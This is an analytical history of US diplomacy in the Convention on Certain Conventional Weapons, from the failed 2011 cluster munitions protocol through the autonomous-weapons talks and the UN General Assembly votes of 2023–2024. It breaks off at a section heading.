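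The United States had for years praised the CCW as the place where the major military powers could agree on rules, and in 2011 most of those powers were ready to accept a protocol on cluster munitions. But the consensus rule that let the United States block treaties it didn't want also let Costa Rica and Norway block this one. The protocol might well have failed under a two-thirds rule too. If all 114 parties had voted, 39 votes against would have defeated it. Costa Rica's group may well have included that many parties, and Switzerland, which was not in the group, also said it could not support the text.

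Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) welcomed the outcome as the defeat of an attempt by the United States and others to weaken the ban. The American delegation said it was deeply disappointed and would keep to its voluntary national policy. Danon told the conference that its failure cast doubt on whether it could make law on cluster munitions at all. He said only time would show whether the Dublin treaty was enough to restrain the states outside it. The parties gave the CCW no mandate for further work on the subject, according to Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol*.

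## 2013 to 2021: autonomous weapons enter the CCW and Washington resists a negotiating mandate

In November 2013, two years after the cluster munitions protocol failed, the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons the following May. They agreed to discuss "emerging technologies" in this area but did not give the meeting a mandate to negotiate. American officials supported the decision, and over the next eight years they argued that the talks belonged in the CCW and that it was too early for a treaty. By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, most of the states that spoke disagreed that it was too early. The United States helped prevent a negotiating mandate there, although Russia caused several of that week's other failures.

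### Understanding before outcomes

The first meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) calls it the first multilateral meeting ever held on fully autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 51 groups in 24 countries that wanted a pre-emptive ban. The campaigners did not object to the forum at this stage, and Wareham told delegates that the coalition was excited to see the CCW take up the subject (*Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, 2014). *Statement to the first informal CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (Stop Killer Robots, 2014) shows that by the last day the coalition was asking for a formal expert group, which it hoped the parties would create that November.

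The United States wanted to go more slowly. Michael Meier, speaking for its delegation at the parties' annual meeting in November, said it was premature to decide where the discussions should lead. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), he said Washington wanted at least five more days of informal talks in 2015. He valued the CCW because it brought together states with "diverse security interests", and he strongly supported campaign groups' participation, even where they disagreed with his government.

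In the same speech, Meier said the United States had long supported a legally binding protocol on anti-vehicle mines and still preferred that outcome. Washington therefore accepted treaty-making in the CCW but objected, at least for the time being, to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The parties held a second informal meeting in April 2015. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Meier (2015) said the CCW was the relevant framework because it focuses on international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. He again asked delegates to concentrate on understanding the issues rather than trying to decide on outcomes. In its closing statement, the U.S. Delegation also cited the CCW's "mix of policy, military, and technical experts" as a reason for preferring it.

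The expertise argument is weaker than the one about membership. Governments choose their own delegates and could send the same lawyers, officers and engineers to a treaty conference anywhere, but they could not make Russia or China attend. Expertise does explain why a government might prefer Geneva to the General Assembly's committees in New York, where diplomats cover many subjects.

Human Rights Watch (2015) asked the parties to create a formal group in November 2015, to show that the CCW was more than a discussion forum. The parties instead agreed to hold a third informal meeting in April 2016 that would produce a chair's summary, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning and killer robots*. For the second year running, they chose the informal format that Washington had asked for in 2014.

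American officials had their own outcome in mind. In 2014 Meier had suggested that the parties adopt by consensus a set of best practices for reviewing new weapons, in time for the 2016 Review Conference. He developed the idea at the third informal meeting. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) asked the Review Conference to start work on a non-binding document describing the legal, technical, policy and operational checks a state could make before fielding an autonomous weapon. He said such a document would not endorse developing these weapons.

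The proposal was modest and practical, but it fitted awkwardly with his advice in the same speech to increase understanding "rather than trying to decide possible outcomes", since a non-binding document is also an outcome. In practice, Washington applied its warning about haste mainly to binding rules.

### A formal group with an open-ended task

The Fifth Review Conference created the GGE in December 2016, two and a half years after campaigners first asked for a formal group. The group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. That wording did not commit the group to a treaty or to the American document on weapons reviews.

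In November 2017, when the group began work, the United States produced a briefing paper entitled "Why the U.S. Delegation Does Not Support a Ban on LAWS". A year later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, joined the call for a ban. In 2019 the parties widened the group's task to include clarifying, and possibly developing, the "normative and operational framework" for these weapons. Supporters of a treaty could read that phrase as including new law, and opponents as guidance on existing law. The parties also endorsed eleven guiding principles that year, which Washington wanted the group to build on.

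In September 2020 the U.S. delegation reminded the group that its job was to produce consensus recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference. The delegation's opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), listed six areas where the United States had drafted conclusions, including what the law already required, how states and individuals would be held responsible, and good practice in legal reviews.

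In a second statement from that session, on policy options, the U.S. Delegation (2020) said it had "not been persuaded that a new treaty is necessary", because it considered existing law robust and coherent. It argued that the group should settle the substance before deciding what kind of document to write. It also warned that rapid changes in technology could make codified conclusions obsolete.

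### The case for waiting

The Americans also argued that autonomy could make war less harmful to civilians. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) said that weapons had become more precise over time and that autonomous ones might continue the trend. By 2020 the Americans were calling working out how to obtain these benefits one of the main challenges before the group. According to Bruun, France, Japan and Russia also argued in 2021 that giving some tasks to machines could improve compliance with the law.

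If that is right, a ban written too early could outlaw weapons that would have spared civilians. This is a serious objection to banning all autonomous weapons but a much weaker one to starting negotiations, because by 2021 many treaty supporters wanted to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for instance, wanted to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to put strict limits on the others. The United States could have argued for its preferred exceptions in a negotiation, where it would also have kept its veto.

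The warning about obsolescence is a stronger argument. Amending a protocol takes another consensus, so a badly drafted rule could stay in force for decades, whereas states can revise a code of conduct or a list of good practices fairly easily. States also disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. In 2015 the United States cited that disagreement when it rejected the claim that customary law already prohibited autonomous weapons. Chile replied in 2021 that the parties could settle the definition during negotiations.

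Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) answered by citing the CCW's pre-emptive ban on blinding laser weapons, which the parties adopted in 1995 although they disagreed about whether existing law already made the weapons illegal. The precedent shows that the CCW can act early and that a dispute over existing law need not prevent a new rule. But a rule on autonomous weapons would be considerably harder to draft, because blinding lasers are a narrow class of weapon with one intended effect, while autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

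Bruun lists the United States among the states that warned in 2021, to varying degrees, against premature regulation, along with Australia, Britain, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea and Turkey. These states had no common plan. Russia opposed any new norms or rules, though it could accept a manual or a compendium of existing law. France had worked with Germany on a proposal that inspired the chair to suggest prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones. The United States took a position between these two, opposing a treaty but willing to write new non-binding standards.

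### The chair's draft and the code of conduct

The GGE met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any previous year. In September most states that gave a view wanted new law. Human Rights Watch counted at least 20 of them, plus the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. India, Russia and the United States were the most prominent states that called existing law sufficient.

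The chair, Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, tried to move in stages. He proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration recording what states agreed on and give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". Under the draft, the group would "negotiate" that instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021).

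On 2 December, the first day of the group's last session, the American official Josh Dorosin rejected a legally binding instrument. He said the best way to make progress was "the development of a non-binding code of conduct", which would encourage responsible behaviour and compliance with the law. The United States wanted the parties to spend the next two years considering the code. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reports that India also criticised the idea of a binding agreement the same day.

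The code was a broader version of what the Americans had been offering since 2014. Judging by their 2020 proposals, it might have called for a clear chain of command, rigorous testing, training for commanders and operators, and legal reviews early in a weapon's development. Few governments would object to these measures, but a state could comply with all of them and still field a weapon that chose human targets by itself.

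The proposal "received little support", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021). The organisation opposed voluntary measures, which it expected to lead to widespread development and use of these weapons. Treaty supporters also had reason to be wary, because no treaty negotiations would have taken place during the two years spent on a code. Portugal's separate suggestion of a compendium of existing law met similar resistance. Portugal said a compendium would not rule out a treaty, but several treaty opponents took up the idea as a way forward, and the Philippines called it a "distraction".

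During the first two days of the session, Palestine's delegation summed up the wider complaint by saying that many of the states that called the CCW the only appropriate forum also insisted that there should be no negotiations in it (Acheson 2021, *Good faith and ambition need apply*). Ray Acheson, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported on these meetings as a campaigner for a treaty. The criticism applied to the United States, which had praised the forum since 2014 but opposed using it to write binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Americans could answer that they were using the forum to write non-binding rules, and that consensus requires persuading the states that disagree.

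The group did not accept the chair's draft at the session. The United States, India and Turkey said adopting his political declaration as written was premature because it went too far and did not reflect language the group had already agreed. On 8 December, the last day, the United States also objected to the word "instrument" in the mandate because it thought the word suggested a treaty.

Russia rejected the chair's approach altogether and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged, as did India. Bruun writes that many delegations regarded Russia as a major obstacle. A later SIPRI account places more emphasis on India and Cuba, which objected to most of the text. Cuba objected even though it was on Human Rights Watch's list of states that wanted a treaty, which shows that a state could oppose the chair's draft without opposing new law.

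Pecsteen had to issue most of his draft as a chair's summary, which carried less weight than an agreed text. The group's own report consisted of a few paragraphs and recommended no mandate, so the Review Conference had to settle the question itself.

### The Sixth Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021, with Yann Hwang of France presiding. Guterres asked it for "an ambitious plan" to prohibit weapons that could choose targets and kill people without human involvement. Sri Lanka's mission (2021) asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within the CCW. Many supporters of a treaty still wanted to use the convention, as did states that were less specific about the outcome they wanted. Sweden called the CCW an effective and relevant way to respond to new weapons technology and welcomed further discussion there. New Zealand was less patient, and said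 the CCW could not be a forum that began discussions on the most pressing weapons issues and then failed to conclude them.

Campaigners regularly said that a majority of countries wanted a treaty, but that count depends on including states that had endorsed the goal only through regional groups or the Non-Aligned Movement. Human Rights Watch named 40 countries that had called for new law, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. Forty is well short of a majority of the CCW's parties, which already numbered 118 in 2014, and the list included Egypt and Nigeria, which were not parties. It is safer to say that supporters were a clear majority of the states that took a position in the debate.

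Delegates worked out a compromise in private consultations, and the chair of the responsible committee presented it on 16 December. The conference adopted it the next day. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes the new mandate, under which the GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It could take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention" and other options. The group would meet for ten days in 2022.

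The reference to existing protocols let treaty supporters table a draft protocol, and "other options" left room for a code of conduct. The text was somewhat wider than the simple renewal Russia had wanted, but it no longer contained the words "negotiate" or "instrument" and did not require anyone to work towards a binding agreement. Nearly all the delegations that spoke on 16 December regretted its lack of ambition, according to Acheson's *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (2021). Austria said the argument for accepting something rather than nothing was not very convincing on such an urgent subject.

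The American delegation defended the result. When some states asked whether multilateralism was eroding, the delegation replied that disappointment was not failure. It said the essence of multilateralism was to recognise differences and "stay committed to keep working until we can achieve consensus". Acheson called this misleading, arguing that the United States, Russia and a few others could repeatedly block agreement until everyone else gave in.

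The American defence of the CCW makes sense if states are likely to change their positions. Some positions had moved by 2021. The group seemed close to agreeing that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, and the United States, like the majority, preferred to regulate how a weapon is used rather than how autonomous it is. But Washington's position on whether to negotiate a treaty had barely changed since 2014. Waiting also affected the two sides differently, since governments could keep developing the weapons while the talks continued.

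### What Washington blocked, and what Russia did

On the final day Russia refused to accept more than ten days of GGE meetings in 2022, though most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. According to *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* (Acheson, 2021), the United States argued for two extra days and Russia dismissed its reasons as "artificial". Russia also removed a reference to the humanitarian harm caused by cluster munitions, a decision to hold consultations on incendiary weapons, and three days of talks on anti-vehicle mines. Cuba supported Russia each time. Washington had said in 2014 that it still wanted a binding protocol on anti-vehicle mines.

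Sixteen states responded with a joint statement that states should invoke the veto "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted". The sixteen included Austria, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, as well as American allies such as Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. Spain argued that if every delegation but one could agree on more days, consensus meant following the others.

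The table separates the main disputes over autonomous weapons in December 2021.

| Proposal | American position | Other opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to negotiate a binding instrument | Opposed | Russia, India, Israel and others | Not adopted |
| Mandate to work towards an "instrument" of unspecified form | Objected to the word | Russia and India wanted the old mandate | Replaced by "possible measures" |
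| Political declaration, as the chair drafted it | Called it premature | India, Turkey, Russia and Cuba | Became a chair's summary |
| Two years of work on a code of conduct | Proposed it | Supporters of a treaty gave it little backing | Not adopted |
| More than ten days of meetings in 2022 | Wanted two extra days | Russia, with support from Cuba | Ten days |

Sources differ on which states were to blame for the lack of a negotiating mandate. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. Stop Killer Robots, writing about the expert session a week earlier, named the United States, Britain, India and Russia, while the Japan Times singled out Japan and the United States. These lists come mostly from what states said in debate. The compromise text had already left out a negotiating mandate, so the president never had to put one to the conference and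 ask who objected.

Even if the United States had supported a negotiating mandate, agreement would have been unlikely, because Russia and India would probably still have refused. If Russia and India had given way instead, the American objection would have been enough to stop a mandate for binding rules. The United States might have accepted a carefully worded weaker mandate, because it had objected to the word "instrument" and to parts of the draft declaration, not to giving the group a wider task. Russia's demand for an unchanged mandate left much less room for a deal.

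Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had argued that the parties should either agree to negotiate or start work on a treaty elsewhere. Afterwards, its arms director, Steve Goose, said that countries needed "a different avenue", and the organisation pointed to the processes that had produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

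## 2022 and 2023: the proposal to leave the CCW and the American reply

After the Sixth Review Conference, campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons began to plan seriously for talks outside the CCW. The next two expert sessions helped their case. Russia held up the March 2022 session for two days, and in July delegations could not agree whether the group should meet for 10 or 20 days in 2023. The United States opposed both a treaty and a change of forum. In early 2023 it told supporters of a treaty that the time for negotiations had not come, and it and its allies submitted a detailed non-binding text to the GGE.

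### The plan for talks elsewhere

Just before the 2021 conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) named two alternatives to the CCW: a standalone process or one through the General Assembly. The fullest version of the plan is Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which Bonnie Docherty, a researcher there and a lecturer at Harvard Law School, wrote with students. She blamed the CCW's lack of results on disagreement about the purpose of the talks, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines, and attempts by Russia and India to silence campaign groups. In the new process, states would commit to a treaty before negotiating it, decide by majority vote and set a deadline. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest.

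She used the landmine and cluster munition treaties as models for a standalone process, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as the model for the other route. In 2016, 123 states voted in the General Assembly to convene a conference on a nuclear ban. The conference, which the nuclear-armed states did not attend, met in March 2017 and again in June and July. It worked under a two-thirds voting rule and adopted the treaty with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the Netherlands, which challenged the final text, could have blocked it alone.

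By Human Rights Watch's count, the three treaties took between seven and 15 months from launch to adoption. At that pace, talks launched in February 2023 would have produced a treaty between September 2023 and May 2024. The seven-month figure, for the nuclear ban, is misleading because it leaves out the conferences of 2013 and 2014 and the working group that built support for that treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could answer that nine years of CCW meetings had already built support for theirs.

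Another weakness of the comparison is that campaigners against autonomous weapons had far less documented harm to civilians to cite in 2022, and the weapons were harder to define. Landmines and cluster munitions had injured large numbers of civilians before the negotiations on them began, and survivors addressed the delegates.

Some governments that wanted a treaty hesitated to leave the CCW. They told Human Rights Watch privately that a rival process might look like bad faith, since states had submitted three new proposals there in March 2022. Docherty replied that work in the CCW could continue in parallel. She also pointed out that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which does not make it the only one.

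Campaigners differed on how sharply to break with the CCW. In March 2023 Wareham called it a "convenient talk shop" and told the GGE that it was time to leave. Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) wrote for Article 36, in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, that the discussions were valuable but that the CCW could not turn them into an adequate result. They wanted states to build up the talks elsewhere without threatening or abandoning the CCW.

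### Seventy states in New York

On 21 October 2022 the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt read a statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The list of states that opens Austria's *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) includes the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia, China, India or Israel.

The 70 states saw an urgent need for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". A government could read that phrase as a call for a treaty or for a code of conduct. The states also supported prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulating the others, an approach diplomats call "two-tier".

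The signatories were just as careful about the forum. They asked the Secretary-General to urge progress towards an outcome at the GGE, and the CCW's parties "together with all UN Member States" to intensify their work. The group Article 36 explained in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* that the drafters had sought broad appeal and had left open both the legal form and whether the CCW was the only way forward.

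The United States therefore signed without changing its position on where to negotiate. Kimball (2022), in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reported that the United States, Britain and France expressed support for the GGE in their own statements that October. Still, treaty supporters and NATO governments had agreed on a text outside the CCW, where Russia could not block it.

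### "Not the right time"

In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. When the news site Breaking Defense asked whether the American government found the call helpful, the State Department (2023) replied that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating. The department wrote that states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they wanted to solve, and that it would be irresponsible to begin a negotiation "that is likely to fail".

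The department wanted the GGE to first clarify what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. It recommended starting from the principles and good practices that the United States and five allies had proposed in March 2022. It argued that treaty supporters should back that proposal too, if only as an intermediate step, because a responsible treaty would need the same preparatory work.

Governments genuinely disagreed about definitions. Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* pointed out that a broad definition would cover even an old landmine, while China's covered only indiscriminate weapons that nobody supervises or can switch off. But Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, accused some governments of dragging out the search for a definition to prevent new rules. Under consensus, the search can drag on even if nobody intends it to, because any state can say that more clarification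 is needed. Completing that work would not commit Washington to a treaty either. In 2024 the United States said that the GGE should clarify the law and then identify "whether any legal gaps exist".

### The Draft Articles

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States expanded their principles into a longer text, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), for the GGE's March 2023 session. Poland had joined by 15 May, making the sponsors the United States and six of its allies. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists Estonia among the sponsors of the version submitted the following year.

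| Article | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons that can never be lawful | No system designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to make attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible |
| 2 | Relying on autonomous functions | Combatants must act in good faith and with due diligence |
| 3 | Distinction | Commanders must intend to strike military objectives or deny an enemy access to them, and the system must be reliable enough |
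| 4 | Proportionality | No use if the commander expects excessive civilian harm |
| 5 | Precautions | Commanders assess feasible steps, such as warnings, monitoring, or changing the place or time |
| 6 | Accountability | Training, clear controls, a responsible chain of command, and investigations |
| 7 | Legal status | The articles create no legal obligation |

Suppose a commander wants to send a drone to search a valley for armoured vehicles. Under the Draft Articles, its developers should have tested it and reviewed its legality. The commander would have to consider how many civilians are likely to be in the valley and how well the drone can tell a tank from a tractor, and might need to shorten the flight or narrow the search area. The Draft Articles set no maximum flight time or search area. They also left states free to build a drone that finds and attacks soldiers, whereas Austria and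 Palestine proposed in the same session to ban weapons that target people.

Article 1 does set a substantial limit, since it lets states develop only systems whose effects commanders can anticipate and control as the law requires. This would exclude a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Stop Killer Robots' *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* (2023) praised the suggested limits on how long, how widely and how heavily a weapon operates, and the advice on reducing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The campaign mainly objected that none of this would be binding. Moyes and Sohrabi found that the sponsors had done little beyond restating existing law to clarify which weapons were prohibited.

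At its May session, the GGE adopted neither this text nor any of the competing proposals, but endorsed four sets of non-binding conclusions about complying with existing law, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in a journal of the American Society of International Law. During the session, the United States joined a statement that Germany (2023) delivered for 52 states, which asked for further work "leading to tangible outcomes".

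In 2024, the United States still called the Draft Articles "the best vehicle" for progress. The articles show that several advanced military powers could write detailed common standards within the CCW. But the sponsors were close allies, and getting Russia or India to accept the text was harder.

The May result hardened opinion among campaigners. Acheson (2023) wrote in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* that the final report "falls far short" of what the risks demand. Article 36 (2023) accused states of using the CCW's procedures to excuse their inaction and told them to turn to the General Assembly. In July, Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

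### The American case for the CCW

The United States gave its fullest defence of the forum in a 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, which described the GGE as "uniquely suitable" because it is an inclusive consensus forum in which all interested states take part. Rules on autonomous weapons will achieve little if the countries that build the weapons ignore them, and most of those countries attend the GGE. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made a related argument in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They doubted that a ban would restrain the states most likely to misuse the weapons, and preferred to let standards develop gradually out of national practice.

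But attending talks does not commit a state to an agreement. Stop Killer Robots reported that Russia, India and Israel made clear in March 2023 that they would not negotiate a legal instrument. Russia, like the United States, favours the forum, and its delegate called the GGE the "optimal platform" in a 2025 debate, according to the UN transcript. The major powers favour the CCW partly because its consensus rule prevents other states from outvoting them.

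The United States responded by urging patience. When Palestine asked delegations in March 2023 to imagine that they did not know which country they represented, the American delegation told states to "trust the process", according to Acheson. This advice is less persuasive because the process has no deadline.

Docherty argued that a treaty could work without the biggest powers. According to Human Rights Watch, more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions and two thirds of those that had produced or used them took part in the Oslo process. No state with nuclear weapons joined the nuclear ban. Participation in a treaty on autonomous weapons might have fallen between the two in 2023. France and Germany favoured a two-tier approach and might conceivably have joined, but Britain, South Korea and Australia were sponsoring the American text.

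The United States also repeated its argument about the expertise in Geneva. But the standalone processes had expertise too, as delegates there heard from mine-clearance workers and the Red Cross. Meier had also praised the CCW in 2014 as a "non-political forum", which is hard to reconcile with Russia's repeated fights over its procedures.

A better version of this argument is that the CCW balances military needs against humanitarian ones, and that a conference of committed treaty supporters might neglect the military side. Human Rights Watch replied that treaty supporters care about security too, citing arms races and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. That reply missed part of the concern, because a government that relies on autonomous defences worries about losing useful weapons as well as about other countries acquiring them.

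Mexico and Chile argued in March 2023 that if existing law were enough, as the opposing position held, there would be no reason to have the CCW or other weapons treaties at all. The United States could answer that the forum also helps states apply existing law. But governments adopted the CCW's protocols because they thought general principles needed specific rules for particular weapons.

American officials have seldom said outright that armies obey rules better when they have agreed to them, although their preference for consensus suggests that they believe it. They came closest in Irish-led talks on the use of explosive weapons in towns, where the delegation asked in its *U.S. Opening Statement* for a text that "militarily active states are able to sign up to".

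The obvious objection is that states can easily observe a rule that requires little of them. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, speaking about the American political declaration on military AI, told Breaking Defense that a state could endorse voluntary principles and then violate them "with impunity". Article 7 of the Draft Articles raises the same problem. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, defended the gradual approach. She said that debates about bans concentrate on weapons nobody is yet developing and that confidence-building measures would apply to existing uses of AI.

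The record of compliance does not settle whether to leave the CCW. According to Human Rights Watch, no party to the cluster munitions treaty had used the weapons between its adoption and November 2022. But the countries that joined were probably the ones least inclined to use them, so the treaty explains only part of that restraint. Adopting rules by consensus does not guarantee compliance either. Russia accepted the CCW's amended protocol on mines and booby-traps in 2005, and Ukrainian officials have since accused its forces of booby-trapping corpses, which the protocol forbids.

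Finally, the United States warned that efforts without all interested states, or without consensus, "may lead to fragmentation and divergent approaches". It was "strongly opposed" to parallel initiatives that would undermine the GGE, although it accepted that regional conferences and the General Assembly could help to build common understanding. The concern is reasonable, because small foreign ministries have few disarmament experts, two treaties might define the same weapon differently, and states with a better option elsewhere have less reason to compromise in Geneva, as happened with landmines in 1997. But in 2007 Norway's rival talks helped to push the CCW into negotiating on cluster munitions.

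The United States had itself been willing to work outside consensus forums, and has objected to parallel processes mainly when they might produce binding rules it did not want. In 2011 Koh saw no problem with having two treaties on cluster munitions. In November 2022 the United States endorsed the Irish-led declaration on explosive weapons. In February 2023 it launched its own voluntary declaration on military AI, including autonomous weapons. The State Department said that this declaration had a wider scope than the GGE and complemented it.

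### What a veto protects

The United States does not need a veto to stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons, but a ban would affect it even if it never joined. Its veto in the CCW helps it limit those effects as long as other states keep the talks there, though the veto cannot stop them from adopting a ban elsewhere.

A treaty rule can grow into customary law, which binds nearly all states, but the risk to the United States is fairly small. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a treaty rule can become custom quickly only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affects. The main developers of autonomous weapons would surely be among those states. A state that consistently objects while a custom is forming can also usually avoid being bound by it.

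Stigma is probably a bigger concern. Human Rights Watch told the GGE in 2023 that a treaty could influence states outside it by setting norms and "stigmatizing problematic technology or practices". American officials have taken that possibility seriously with other weapons. During the Irish-led talks, the United States (2020) said it could not join an initiative that would "stigmatize" explosive weapons, which it called legitimate means of warfare. It eventually endorsed the declaration, which suggests it objects less to an outside process when it finds the text acceptable.

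A strict treaty could also affect American allies. Japan, South Korea and Australia operate the American Aegis naval defence system, and Poland and Germany have bought Patriot batteries. Both systems can select and engage incoming threats by themselves. An ally that joined such a treaty might have to limit how it used these weapons, or ask what American forces were doing from its bases. Few treaty supporters want to ban missile defences, and Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty shows that allies can protect joint operations. But the United States would have one vote at most, so it would have to rely on its allies to get a similar clause.

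The most important disagreement may be over wording. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the phrase "meaningful human control", on which Human Rights Watch wants to build a treaty. In its 2024 submission, the United States described an operator who presses a button without thinking to approve every strike a computer recommends. That person controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Conversely, an Air Force system that takes over a plane to stop it from hitting the ground removes control from the pilot but does what the pilot wants.

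If a large group of states wrote "meaningful human control" into a treaty, journalists, parliaments and courts would probably start to judge American weapons by that standard too. In the CCW, the United States can keep the phrase out of any agreed text. The signatories of the October 2022 statement avoided a dispute over the phrase by asking for "appropriate control, judgement and involvement".

The choice of forum matters so much to Washington partly because its veto in the CCW gives it influence over what other states write. It would lose that influence if enough of them left.

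### States outside the two earlier treaties

The landmine and cluster munition treaties offer the best test of whether rules can influence countries that reject them. Docherty's figures mostly concern members. By late 2022, parties to the landmine treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks. Human Rights Watch wrote that many of the 47 countries outside the cluster munitions treaty that held stocks were phasing them out. That would be strong evidence that the treaty influences non-members, but the organisation did not say how many countries were doing so.

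American practice changed a good deal. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and its only reported use since was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. It last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003, and one further strike was reported in Yemen in 2009. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them and blamed a political climate that made export approvals hard to get. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the landmine treaty influenced the conduct of states that never joined, including the United States.

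The treaties cannot explain all of this, since the American military had largely stopped using anti-personnel mines before 1997. Official policy was also easy to reverse. President Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that restriction in January 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped its deadline for giving up cluster munitions with high failure rates, a year before it was due to take effect.

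In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells containing submunitions, because ordinary shells were running short. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had not joined the cluster munitions treaty. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that Britain was a party to it and discouraged the use of such weapons, as Article 21 requires. The deliveries went ahead despite allied disapproval, and German media reported in 2024 that some of the shells had come from an American depot in Germany, which is also a party to the treaty.

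In November 2024 the United States went further and approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which did belong to the landmine treaty. The following July, Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty, which has no clause on suspension and does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war.

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia. In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Humanitarian Disarmament* (2025), nearly 100 campaigns and organisations acknowledged that attacks "on multiple fronts" had challenged the progress of the past three decades.

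These withdrawals are the best evidence for the American view that a ban is fragile when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it. The five governments gave up weapons that Russia kept, then withdrew when they began to fear an invasion. Members of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure to withdraw, perhaps sooner, since a country short of soldiers might find autonomous weapons more useful than mines.

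The withdrawals are weaker evidence that consensus produces a better rule. Most members of both treaties stayed, and no consensus forum had ever offered those five countries a ban that included Russia. The alternative was the CCW's amended mines protocol, which allows anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. That protocol still binds all five countries and Russia.

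## 2023 and 2024: the United States votes for the first two General Assembly resolutions

In October 2023 Austria took the question of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The United States had spent almost ten years arguing that the subject belonged in the CCW, but it voted for Austria's resolution that year and for a second one in 2024. In the first, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report, and in the second it arranged informal consultations in New York. Neither resolution opened negotiations. Russia defended the CCW in much the same words as the United States and voted against both.

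| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting no | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | Yes |
| Full Assembly, 22 December 2023 (resolution 78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | Yes |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Yes |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 (resolution 79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Yes |

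### A request for a report

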